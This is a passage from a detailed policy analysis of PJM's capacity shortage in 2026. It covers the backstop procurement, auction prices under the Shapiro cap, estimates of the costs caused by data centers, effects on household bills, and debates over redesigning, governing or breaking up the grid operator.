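A target of 630 megawatts would also make the 790-megawatt gas plant too big to win, because PJM accepts only whole offers and doesn't want to exceed its target. Batteries, smaller plants and upgrades would have a better chance.

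PJM wanted to choose the backstop plants before its December auction for 2029/30, so that their owners could offer the capacity there. Because of the delay, the auction now comes first. Under the July rules, a new plant that sells capacity in an auction is ineligible for a backstop contract. Unless PJM has changed this rule, a developer could have a reason to skip the December auction and hope for a longer contract in March, which would make the auction's shortage look worse.

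### Which years could it help?

The purchase cannot help in the year that begins in June 2027, because PJM will choose the winners only three weeks before that year starts. It can help only a little in the following year, even though that year's shortfall determines how much PJM buys. Demand response and a few quick upgrades or batteries might be ready by the summer of 2028.

The best candidates for 2029 and 2030 are projects that already have agreements to connect to the grid. The fastest 15 percent of plants take two to three years from that point, so a developer who has an agreement but lacks financing could start building after May 2027 and finish between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The contract could help these projects get built, as long as permits or equipment aren't also holding them up.

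Projects from the 2026 round will take longer. PJM expects to finish studying them in 2028. The White House asked for a fast track for backstop winners, but PJM decided not to create one. Many would open in 2031 or 2032, if they met the deadline at all. A plant due in June 2032 could be almost three years late before PJM canceled its contract.

By then, demand may have grown enough to use up the new supply. PJM's requirement rises by about 2,700 megawatts between 2028/29 and 2029/30. At that pace, two and a half years of growth would use up even the original 6,831 megawatts. The backstop could still reduce the risk of blackouts from about 2030. Until then, PJM has to depend mostly on existing plants, projects already under way and slower growth in demand.

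## Who pays for the shortage?

Until new plants arrive, PJM's customers pay more for the plants they already have. The cost of a year's capacity rose from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $16.4 billion for 2028/29. The market monitor attributes nearly half the cost of the last four auctions to data centers, but other customers pay most of it because everyone in an area pays the same price.

### One price for every megawatt

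Suppose PJM needs 90 megawatts of capacity, and plant owners offer exactly that much at $50 per megawatt per day or less. The price is $50, and customers pay $4,500 a day. Then a data center raises the need to 100 megawatts, and the only owner with 10 more wants $300. Every seller now receives $300, so customers pay $30,000 a day. An 11 percent increase in demand has raised the cost more than sixfold. Only $3,000 of the $25,500 increase goes to the plant that supplied the extra power, and the rest goes to plants whose owners would have accepted $50.

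PJM pays a single price for capacity to give owners a reason to offer it at cost. But when builders can't respond to a high price in time, customers pay that price and get little new supply.

In a real auction, PJM sets a price schedule beforehand for each amount of capacity, with higher prices for smaller amounts. If the offers run out before PJM reaches its target, this schedule sets the price instead of the last offer. A temporary cap now limits the price, which reached the cap in each of the last three auctions. The table comes from PJM's report on the July 2026 auction, which also estimates what the price would have been without the cap.

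| Year | Price per megawatt-day | Price without the cap (estimate) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | – | $10.9 billion |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | – | $9.3 billion |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | – | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
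| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

For 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion for the year. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 of those megawatts and will earn about $62 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. The other 99.6 percent goes to existing plants and demand response. Some of that money may keep open old plants that would otherwise close.

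The totals overstate what customers pay. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they are partly or wholly protected from the auction price. The jump after 2024/25 also started from an unusually low point. The total cost has risen by about half since 2018/19.

### The monitor's calculation

Monitoring Analytics estimates the data centers' share by rerunning each auction with the plant owners' actual offers but without data centers in PJM's demand forecast. It attributes to data centers the difference between what customers paid and what they would have paid in the rerun.

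| Year | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The first three years add up to $23.1 billion. The July 2026 auction brings the total to $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, according to figures Bowring gave Utility Dive.

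The data centers' share has fallen even though PJM expects more of them each year. The main reason is probably the cap, which limits the price in the real auction and therefore how far it can exceed the price in the rerun without data centers. Without them, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion, which implies a price of roughly $200 if PJM had bought a similar amount of capacity. If the real price had been $530 instead of $333, the monitor would have attributed far more of the cost to data centers.

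Most of the cost attributed to data centers comes from ones that haven't been built yet. For 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion to them, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. This split depends on the order in which the monitor removed data centers from its calculation. It removed the unbuilt ones first, which left supply less tight, so removing the existing ones lowered the price much less. The existing ones' share would probably have been larger if the monitor had removed them first.

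PJM was short of capacity in the last two auctions, so it didn't buy enough for all the data centers in its forecast. The data centers that haven't been built raised customers' costs mainly by keeping the auction price at the cap.

### Is it fair to blame data centers?

The Data Center Coalition is partly right to blame years of underinvestment in the grid rather than its own members. If developers had built more plants when prices were low, the same data centers would have raised the price much less. Data centers also pay for capacity, as other customers do. At the latest price, the 8.2 gigawatts they drew at the July 2025 peak would cost them about $0.9 billion a year. That is only around 6 percent of the total, however, and it does not compensate other customers for the price increase.

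The monitor answered the argument about supply by saying that the tight market was "not the result of organic load growth", the American Public Power Association reported in June 2025. It called attributing the high prices to just supply and demand misleading, since nearly all the new demand came from data centers. This explains what changed, but it is a less convincing basis for dividing the bill, because the shortage depends on total demand, and an old factory uses as much capacity as a new data center of the same size.

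The reruns also assume that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers. Some owners might have closed old plants if they expected low prices, which would have pushed the price back up and reduced the data centers' share. PJM gives a similar warning about its own estimates of prices without the cap, because it doesn't know how sellers would have changed their offers. PJM (2024) had already disputed an earlier set of the monitor's reruns, which did not single out data centers.

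A rival explanation shows how much these estimates can overlap. Boswall and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who reconstructed PJM's reliability model, argue that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts. They calculate that correcting this would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction, even though PJM would have bought only 14 megawatts less, and $4.9 billion in the 2026/27 auction.

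Adding those savings to the monitor's figures for the same two years comes to $28.2 billion of the $30.8 billion total. That would leave only $2.6 billion to pay for two years of capacity, less than customers paid even when power was plentiful, so the two estimates must count some of the same money twice. Either fewer data centers or a higher count of existing plants would have relieved the shortage, so whichever change a researcher tests first accounts for most of the savings.

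The monitor's main finding still seems right. Data centers account for nearly all the growth in demand PJM expects this decade, and when supply is this tight, a few gigawatts of demand can change prices sharply. The $23.1 billion figure is less certain, and it doesn't mean that data centers owe that amount.

### The Shapiro price cap

After the price jumped in July 2024, consumer advocates from several states warned that the planned cap could reach $696 per megawatt-day and the total cost $37 billion, according to EUCI's *Consumer advocates from multiple states seek FERC relief from crushing capacity rates*. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, challenged PJM's rules at FERC. In early 2025 he and PJM agreed on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions, and FERC approved the deal.

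The price floor was a concession to investors. It is higher than the main auction price in any year from 2018/19 to 2024/25, so plant owners accept a limit on their gains but get some protection if prices collapse again.

The cap was due to expire after the 2027/28 auction. In January 2026, the White House and all 13 governors asked PJM to extend it, and it now covers four auctions, the last of which is the December 2026 auction for 2029/30, according to PJM (2026). PJM sets the underlying limit at $256.75 per megawatt of a gas turbine's full output and divides it by the turbine's reliability rating. At the 79 percent rating for 2028/29, the cap is $325. If PJM uses the same limit for 2029/30, when the rating is 76 percent, the cap will be about $338.

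The monitor estimated that the cap reduced costs by $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, and PJM used a simulation to estimate a further saving of $13.3 billion for 2028/29. These savings are relative to the much higher price without the cap, and customers still pay far more than they did in 2024.

The case against the cap is that it discourages companies from building the plants that would end the shortage. PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment. At $325, a new 1,000-megawatt gas plant would earn $94 million a year from capacity, instead of $160 million at $555. The lower revenue could keep a bank from lending the money to build it.

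The auctions give mixed evidence on how much supply the cap has kept out. In December 2025, PJM rejected 810 megawatts of offers priced above the cap, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). In July 2026, the cap excluded only about 77 megawatts. Most of the other offers PJM didn't accept were for winter only, which PJM can use only if it pairs them with summer-only offers. In PJM's simulation without the cap, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for an additional 77 megawatts.

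That calculation leaves out developers who saw the cap and never made an offer. New plants and upgrades fell from 774 megawatts in the December auction to about 525 in July, Utility Dive noted, although the cap was nearly the same in both. Both auctions were also held too late for even a very high price to get many new gas plants built in time.

Price is only one obstacle. A New Jersey state inquiry, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), found that constraints outside the market were slowing new supply. It also reported that investors were wary because they didn't know how many data centers would arrive or how PJM would change its rules.

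So far, the cap has probably saved customers a lot of money without reducing the grid's supply much. That could change if the cap stays, because officials have already extended the temporary cap once, and a developer planning a plant for 2032 may reasonably expect them to do it again.

### From the auction to the household bill

PJM charges utilities and other retail suppliers for capacity, largely according to how much electricity their customers use when demand peaks. The suppliers then recover the money from households and other customers through the supply part of the bill, under rules that differ by state.

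Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts at the peak. At PJM's ratio for 2028/29, its supplier needs about 2.8 kilowatts of accredited capacity. The table shows what that capacity costs the household at different auction prices, using this ratio throughout and assuming the supplier passes on the full price.

| Auction price per megawatt-day | Cost to the household per month |
|---|---|
| $28.92 (2024/25) | $2.50 |
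| $269.92 (2025/26) | $23 |
| $325 (2028/29) | $28 |
| $554.72 (2028/29 without the cap) | $48 |

The largest increase in bills came in June 2025, when the 2025/26 price took effect. New Jersey's utility regulator announced increases of about 17 percent for typical customers of PSE&G and Atlantic City Electric, and 20 percent for those of Jersey Central Power & Light. ComEd, which serves Chicago, said its average residential customer would pay about $10.60 more a month. In Pennsylvania, PPL's default price for electricity supply rose by 16 percent. The increase in the whole bill was a smaller percentage because the bill also includes delivery charges.

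Maryland's ratepayer advocate estimated that the 2025/26 auction could raise bills by 2 to 24 percent depending on location within the state, Utility Dive reported. The capacity price in Baltimore's zone was $466 per megawatt-day because power lines limited imports. In Virginia and West Virginia, the big utilities own many of their power plants, so income from those plants offsets much of what their customers pay for capacity.

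Capacity is also only part of the reason bills have risen. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to Utility Dive. The new capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025, and a rough calculation from the auction totals suggests that capacity costs rose by about $7 billion, less than a third of the total increase. Most of the rest would be energy and transmission. Bowring says data centers have raised those costs too, but his $23.1 billion figure covers only capacity. Fuel prices and the weather also affect energy costs.

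Later auctions should add less to bills. Between 2025/26 and 2028/29, the example household's monthly capacity cost rises by about $5. Without the cap, it would rise by about $25.

### Special rates for data centers

Several states have approved special rates that make very large customers pay more of the costs they cause, usually through long contracts and minimum payments.

Ohio's utility commission approved a new rate for AEP Ohio's data center customers in July 2025. For up to 12 years, a new data center larger than 25 megawatts has to pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. If it reserves 1,000 megawatts and draws only 500, it pays for 850. This protects other customers from paying for lines and substations that nobody uses. It also discourages speculative requests. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts before the new rate, and the total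 fell to about 13 gigawatts afterward.

Virginia's rate class for Dominion Energy, which takes effect in 2027, goes further. Customers of at least 25 megawatts must sign up for 14 years and pay for 85 percent of the delivery capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generation. Virginia can include generation because Dominion owns power plants and recovers their cost through rates that the state sets. AEP Ohio owns only the wires, so its special rate doesn't cover power plants.

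Neither rate undoes the effect of data centers on the auction price. A data center in Columbus may pay for its own substation and for every megawatt of capacity it uses, but a household in Baltimore still pays more because the data center has raised the price for everyone. Neither state has authority over data centers or electric bills in the other.

A state also cannot set a different price in PJM's auction for its own residents. In a paper for the backstop talks, Monitoring Analytics (2026) cited *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016). Maryland had guaranteed a new gas plant an income that differed from PJM's auction price, and the Supreme Court ruled that this interfered with federal authority over the wholesale market.

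PJM can set wholesale charges with FERC's approval, but it can't tell a utility how to divide them between data centers and households. In August 2026, Boswall and colleagues wrote that no PJM state had yet adopted a policy to pass the cost of the backstop purchase on to the data centers responsible.

### The push for a separate auction

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies couldn't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, and that the only way to keep it was "to run a separate auction". In that auction, data centers that couldn't arrange their own generation would buy capacity under 15-year contracts. Everyone else would stay in the regular auction, where data centers would no longer affect the price.

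This would deal with the auction price directly, which state rates can't do. But households would save only if the existing plants stayed in their auction. If owners could sell those plants' capacity to data centers for more, households would have to match that price or lose the capacity.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's ratepayer advocate, first asked PJM for a smaller change, an updated demand forecast before the December auction. In its letter of 28 August, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the office noted that Exelon, which owns ComEd and the utilities serving Baltimore and Philadelphia, had cut its list of high-probability projects from 18 gigawatts to 11.

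Updating the demand forecast alone might not have saved customers much. If PJM lowered its forecast for 2029/30 by 6 gigawatts and supply stayed the same as in July, it would still be almost 4 gigawatts short, and the price would probably stay at the cap. To bring the price down, PJM would have to remove many more data centers from the auction or find more supply.

By late November, the advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio were asking FERC to postpone the 9 December auction and order a separate one for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They warned that FERC might not be able to undo the results later. PJM's board had already refused to delay the auction. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that the cap protected customers and that leaving out data centers could reduce the supply PJM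 secured.

PJM's lawyers told FERC that such a "sweeping change" couldn't be settled in an emergency case less than two weeks before the auction. Their objection to the timing is reasonable, since sellers had prepared their offers under the existing rules. But the advocates had brought up the forecast in August, and the delivery year was two and a half years away, so a short delay would have left PJM more time between auction and delivery than it had in its last two auctions. FERC had apparently not ruled by 5 December.

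## Does PJM's market need to be redesigned or broken up?

PJM's market probably needs a better way to pay for new power plants. PJM set out several options in a paper on 6 May 2026 but had apparently not settled on one by early December. Some critics want to take utilities or whole states out of PJM, but that would move plants and customers to another grid operator without adding any supply.

### PJM's diagnosis

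In January, PJM's board asked whether the market's basic assumptions still held. PJM (2026) described its paper *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* as an effort to rethink its markets. In his letter introducing the paper, David Mills called the situation "not tenable."

In the slides for *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, PJM's chief economist argues that electricity needs a capacity market for two reasons (Graf, 2026). First, most customers pay a flat monthly rate, so they have no financial reason to use less when the grid is short. Second, PJM can't deliver power during a shortage only to the customers whose suppliers arranged it in advance. A supplier that pays for plants years ahead therefore protects its competitors' customers too, which tempts every supplier to let others pay.

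PJM buys capacity for everyone through auctions and spreads the cost among them. Over nearly 20 years, investors built more than 40 gigawatts of plants at their own risk. But the design was based on the assumptions that demand would grow slowly, that a plant would take about three years to build and that investors would rely on prices set one year at a time. Graf now estimates that construction takes four to six years or more and expects the shortage to last about a decade.

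PJM argues that high prices, which should attract investors, now lead politicians to impose price caps. The caps scare investors off, so the shortage continues and prices stay high. PJM calls this a "credibility trap" and traces it to a mistaken assumption. The market's designers expected most customers to have long-term contracts shielding them from price spikes, but many never got them.

The diagnosis is convincing about politics, since officials did cap the price and then extend the cap. But it is less convincing about why new plants haven't been built, because even investors who trusted the price completely would still have to wait for turbines and permits. Knowledge Problem's *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy*, a commentary on the paper, praises PJM's candor about its failed assumptions but finds that the paper doesn't solve the problem.

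### The options

PJM did not recommend any of its options. Mills wrote that the choice belonged to people with "democratic accountability", such as state regulators and legislators (Camacho, 2026, *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*). The table summarizes Graf's slides.

| Option | How it would work | Tradeoff PJM names | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term contracts (Path A) | Suppliers secure most of their capacity years before the auction | Less flexibility, and consumers take over some of the investors' risk | 2–4 years |
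| Different levels of reliability (Path B) | PJM cuts off some customers or areas before others | The harder versions need FERC, state regulators and legislatures to act together | Partly near-term, partly long-term |
| More income from energy (Path C) | Energy prices rise much higher in emergencies, and suppliers hold long-term energy contracts | Needs major energy market reforms first and can't help in 2027 or 2028 | About ten years |

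Suppose a supplier needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity and has long-term contracts for 900 of them at $300 per megawatt per day. If the auction price jumps to $555, the supplier pays $325,500 a day instead of $555,000. If the price falls to $100, it pays $280,000 instead of $100,000. Its customers pay more when auction prices are low in return for protection when they are high, and the plant owner gets income it can borrow against. PJM could require suppliers to sign the contracts or could sign them for the suppliers. It would also have to stop plant owners from exploiting buyers who are obliged to sign.

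New Jersey's utility regulator favors a limited number of such contracts alongside the existing auction. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, it warned that consumers could bear too much of the risk because construction costs are so high. It also noted that states face legal limits when they arrange contracts themselves. A federal appeals court struck down New Jersey's earlier attempt in *PPL EnergyPlus v. Solomon*.

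Giving customers different levels of reliability would mean deciding in advance who loses power first. In its paper, PJM describes this as a temporary measure until new plants come online, or a permanent one if they never do, Utility Dive reported. The near-term version was PJM's plan to cut off new data centers first. Graf called that work necessary whichever option the region chose, but FERC rejected the plan in October.

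States could also choose their own standards. Pennsylvania state senator Gene Yaw asked for something close to this in *Comments on PJM White Paper* (Yaw, 2026), a letter to Mills that urged PJM to reward "responsible states" and put surcharges on constrained areas. The idea has some appeal because a state that blocks power plants now shifts part of the risk to its neighbors. But PJM's zones follow utilities' networks, some of which cross state lines, so PJM would need new ways to direct power cuts. A household could also lose power because of a decision by a legislature it had no practical way to influence.

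The energy option would pay plants mainly for the power they deliver in an emergency. A 1,000-megawatt gas plant earns $94 million a year from capacity under the cap. To replace that, its owner would have to sell its full output for about 25 hours a year at $3,700 per megawatt-hour, the price PJM reached in June 2025, ignoring fuel costs. A mild year might have no such hours. Investors would therefore want long-term energy contracts, which PJM thinks banks would trust more than capacity contracts because they depend less on rules that officials can change. High prices would also give data centers a reason to use less power.

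According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, market monitor Joseph Bowring objects that moving money from one market to another doesn't change the economics of connecting data centers without new power plants. Customers could still face high costs. He is right about the immediate shortage, though better emergency prices could lower demand when the shortage is most severe.

PJM suggested combining the options, starting with long-term contracts between 2026 and 2029. Even if new rules were in place by 2028, a plant that took four years to build would not open until 2032. Contracts could help sooner where a developer has permits and equipment but no financing.

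After workshops over the summer, PJM asked for papers in August and posted 33 responses in September. PJM's *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshops* listed another session for 13 November, and recommendations were still to come. In May, Citigroup analyst Ryan Levine had warned that data center projects would move to other regions if PJM took years to decide, Bloomberg reported.

### Holding the auction later

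Exelon, whose utilities deliver power but don't own large power plants, wants a more immediate change. On 3 November it asked FERC to order a "prompt" capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). A prompt auction is held a year or less before the capacity is needed, instead of the three years PJM aims for.

When FERC approved the three-year lead in 2006, it accepted a greater risk of forecasting errors to give developers more notice. Data centers have made those errors larger, and three years is no longer enough notice to build most gas plants. Holding the auction closer to the delivery year would reduce the chance of paying for capacity to serve data centers that don't arrive on time. But it would do even less than the present auction to get new plants built, so it makes more sense alongside long-term contracts. PJM has warned against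 just returning to its old prompt market, which many people thought gave developers too little incentive. FERC had apparently not ruled on Exelon's complaint by early December.

PJM is also considering separate summer and winter auctions, which would let it pay more for plants that work in a freeze. The consulting firm Analysis Group found that the benefits would substantially outweigh the cost of the change, but New Jersey's regulator doubts that separate auctions would attract enough new supply by themselves.

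### Should utilities own power plants again?

Supporters of regulated utilities say PJM's shortage shows the weakness of relying on markets. *PJM's Plan Confirms the Problem Markets Alone Can't Solve*, an article by Meltz for the advocacy group Power for Tomorrow, calls the shortage "a challenge largely avoided in regulated markets". Meltz credits long-term planning and certainty about investment, but gives no figures.

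A plausible reason for the claim is that a utility in a regulated state doesn't have to persuade a bank that auction prices will stay high. The utility plans a plant, the state approves it, and customers repay its cost plus a return. But customers also pay if the plant turns out to be unnecessary.

Utilities in PJM's regulated states can plan and own power plants without leaving PJM, and some are already planning new ones. Two FirstEnergy utilities have reserved turbines for a 1.2-gigawatt project in West Virginia aimed at data centers and are seeking another 3 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova’s gas turbine orders slow* (2026). Utility Dive's *AEP, Amazon sign 960-MW nuclear pact* (2026) reports that AEP signed an agreement with Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy for a 960-megawatt nuclear project in Indiana. Amazon would buy the power under a contract that covers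 the plant's cost. None of these plants is running yet.

Evidence from other regions gives the broader claim little support:

- **MISO.** Most states in this neighboring grid have regulated utilities that own plants. Its 2022 capacity auction still left its northern and central zones about 1.2 gigawatts short, and it needed emergency power from PJM in January 2026.
- **Texas.** The companies that own the wires in most of the state can't own power plants. Private developers have nevertheless added tens of gigawatts of solar farms and batteries since the 2021 blackouts, though few large gas plants.
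- **Virginia.** Dominion Energy plans and owns plants, yet its zone was among the tightest parts of PJM in July 2026.

None of these examples is a fair test. Texas has plenty of land and connects new plants quickly, while Dominion has had to serve the largest cluster of data centers in the country. MISO's shortfall came before most of the AI boom. A better comparison would follow similar plants from proposal to operation under each system. The examples do show that regulated utilities can run short and that private developers can build quickly when other conditions are right. Utility ownership probably makes a gas plant easier to finance, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a turbine.

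### Power producers and the price cap

Independent power producers, by contrast, have long argued that investors will build power plants if officials let prices rise and then leave them alone. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, partly supported this view in April. He warned that extending the price cap without reforming PJM's rules and state permitting would make things worse, Camacho reported.

The producers' case for lifting the cap is reasonable over the long run, but lifting it would have added very little supply in the July 2026 auction.

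The cap covers auctions for delivery years through 2029/30, so the auction PJM had planned for May 2027 would be the first without it. The investment bank Jefferies expected reforms before then that would pay existing plants less and give new ones longer-term income, according to Utility Dive. That would cost customers less than paying every plant the high price. But if PJM cut payments to existing plants too far, some owners would close them, and PJM would lose supply before the new plants were ready.

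### A bigger role for the states

Governors blame PJM for acting too slowly. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told PJM's annual meeting in May that the operator had "failed to get ahead of" the growth in data centers, according to *AI Data Center Boom Risks Breakup of Biggest US Power Grid Operator*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. States want more influence over the rules, which now depend heavily on PJM's voting members, who number more than 500.

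FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, shares their impatience. At a conference on 23 July, she gave PJM and its members until the end of September to agree on reforms, or FERC would impose its own. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reports broad support for a more independent board and more influence for states. In August, PJM (2026) proposed eight reforms meant to let it act faster and to define the states' role more clearly.

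On 30 September, PJM's members considered plans from PJM, consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the members' plan. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) reports that PJM told FERC the states did not find the members' plan satisfactory. PJM's plan would have let states take their own proposals for securing enough supply directly to FERC. The advocacy group Power Play NJ (2026) writes in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* that the members' plan gives states more of a voice but lets companies block such proposals. On 2 November, another group, Consumers for Better Grid (2026), was still urging FERC to act, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM*.

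The limits of FERC's authority over PJM's governance are uncertain. Peskoe (2026) argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* that FERC can change who has the right to file proposals and adjust the committee that nominates PJM's board. The law firm Perkins Coie is more cautious in *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*, citing a 2004 court ruling that stopped FERC from dictating how California's grid operator chose its board. Given that ruling, changing the nominating committee looks risky. FERC would have a stronger legal basis for setting deadlines or voting procedures for rules that directly affect electricity rates.

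Faster decisions would help, but slow voting was only part of the trouble in 2026. FERC also delayed PJM's plans for the backstop purchase and for data centers, partly because PJM had intruded on the states' authority. Letting states submit proposals directly to FERC could help with that problem, but it could also produce conflicting proposals from 14 jurisdictions.

### Leaving or dividing PJM

AEP's chief executive, William Fehrman, said in May that the company was evaluating its PJM membership. He had little confidence in PJM's performance or its process for approving changes, and feared having the same conversations in ten years. Advisor Perspectives reported that AEP might move its transmission lines into a neighboring grid. AEP doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. In October, it raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment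 plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

Swett raised the possibility of a breakup on 12 May, saying PJM "perhaps simply has grown too big to function", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boom Shows Top US Grid ‘Too Big to Function,’ Regulator Says* (2026). A senior White House official also told Bloomberg that a breakup should be considered if necessary. FERC has shown no public sign of beginning one. It might lack the power to order one, because a court has refused to let it choose a grid operator's board.

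A governor can't simply withdraw a state from PJM, because PJM's members are companies. The state would have to get its utilities to leave, and FERC would have to approve the new arrangements. The utilities would need another organization to run their lines, balance supply and demand, and plan reserves. They would also have to settle their remaining obligations to PJM, which could include 15 years of backstop charges. Utilities can change grid operators, as FirstEnergy did when it moved its Ohio network from MISO to PJM in 2011, about two years after asking FERC for permission.

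If AEP left PJM, its power plants and the data centers it serves would go with it, so the same plants would serve the same customers the day after the move. AEP's contracts with large customers include one for a 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio, which is more than all the data centers in PJM drew in July 2025. PJM's shortage might shrink, but the grid AEP joined would take on any gap between AEP's supply and demand.

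Dividing PJM could increase the generating capacity the region needs, because demand peaks at different hours in different areas. Suppose a grid with a peak of 166 gigawatts splits into two grids with peaks of 70 and 100. At a 20 percent reserve, the undivided grid needs 199.2 gigawatts of capacity, while the two smaller grids need a total of 204. Agreements to share reserves could reduce the difference, but the new operators would have to negotiate them.

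A smaller grid could still add supply eventually if it approved plants faster or gave investors more confidence. SPP's quick studies for plants built beside a large customer suggest that grid operators' rules can make some difference. But leaving PJM would take years, and developers might delay projects until they knew which market they were building in. States that want utilities to build plants can already allow it without those utilities leaving PJM.
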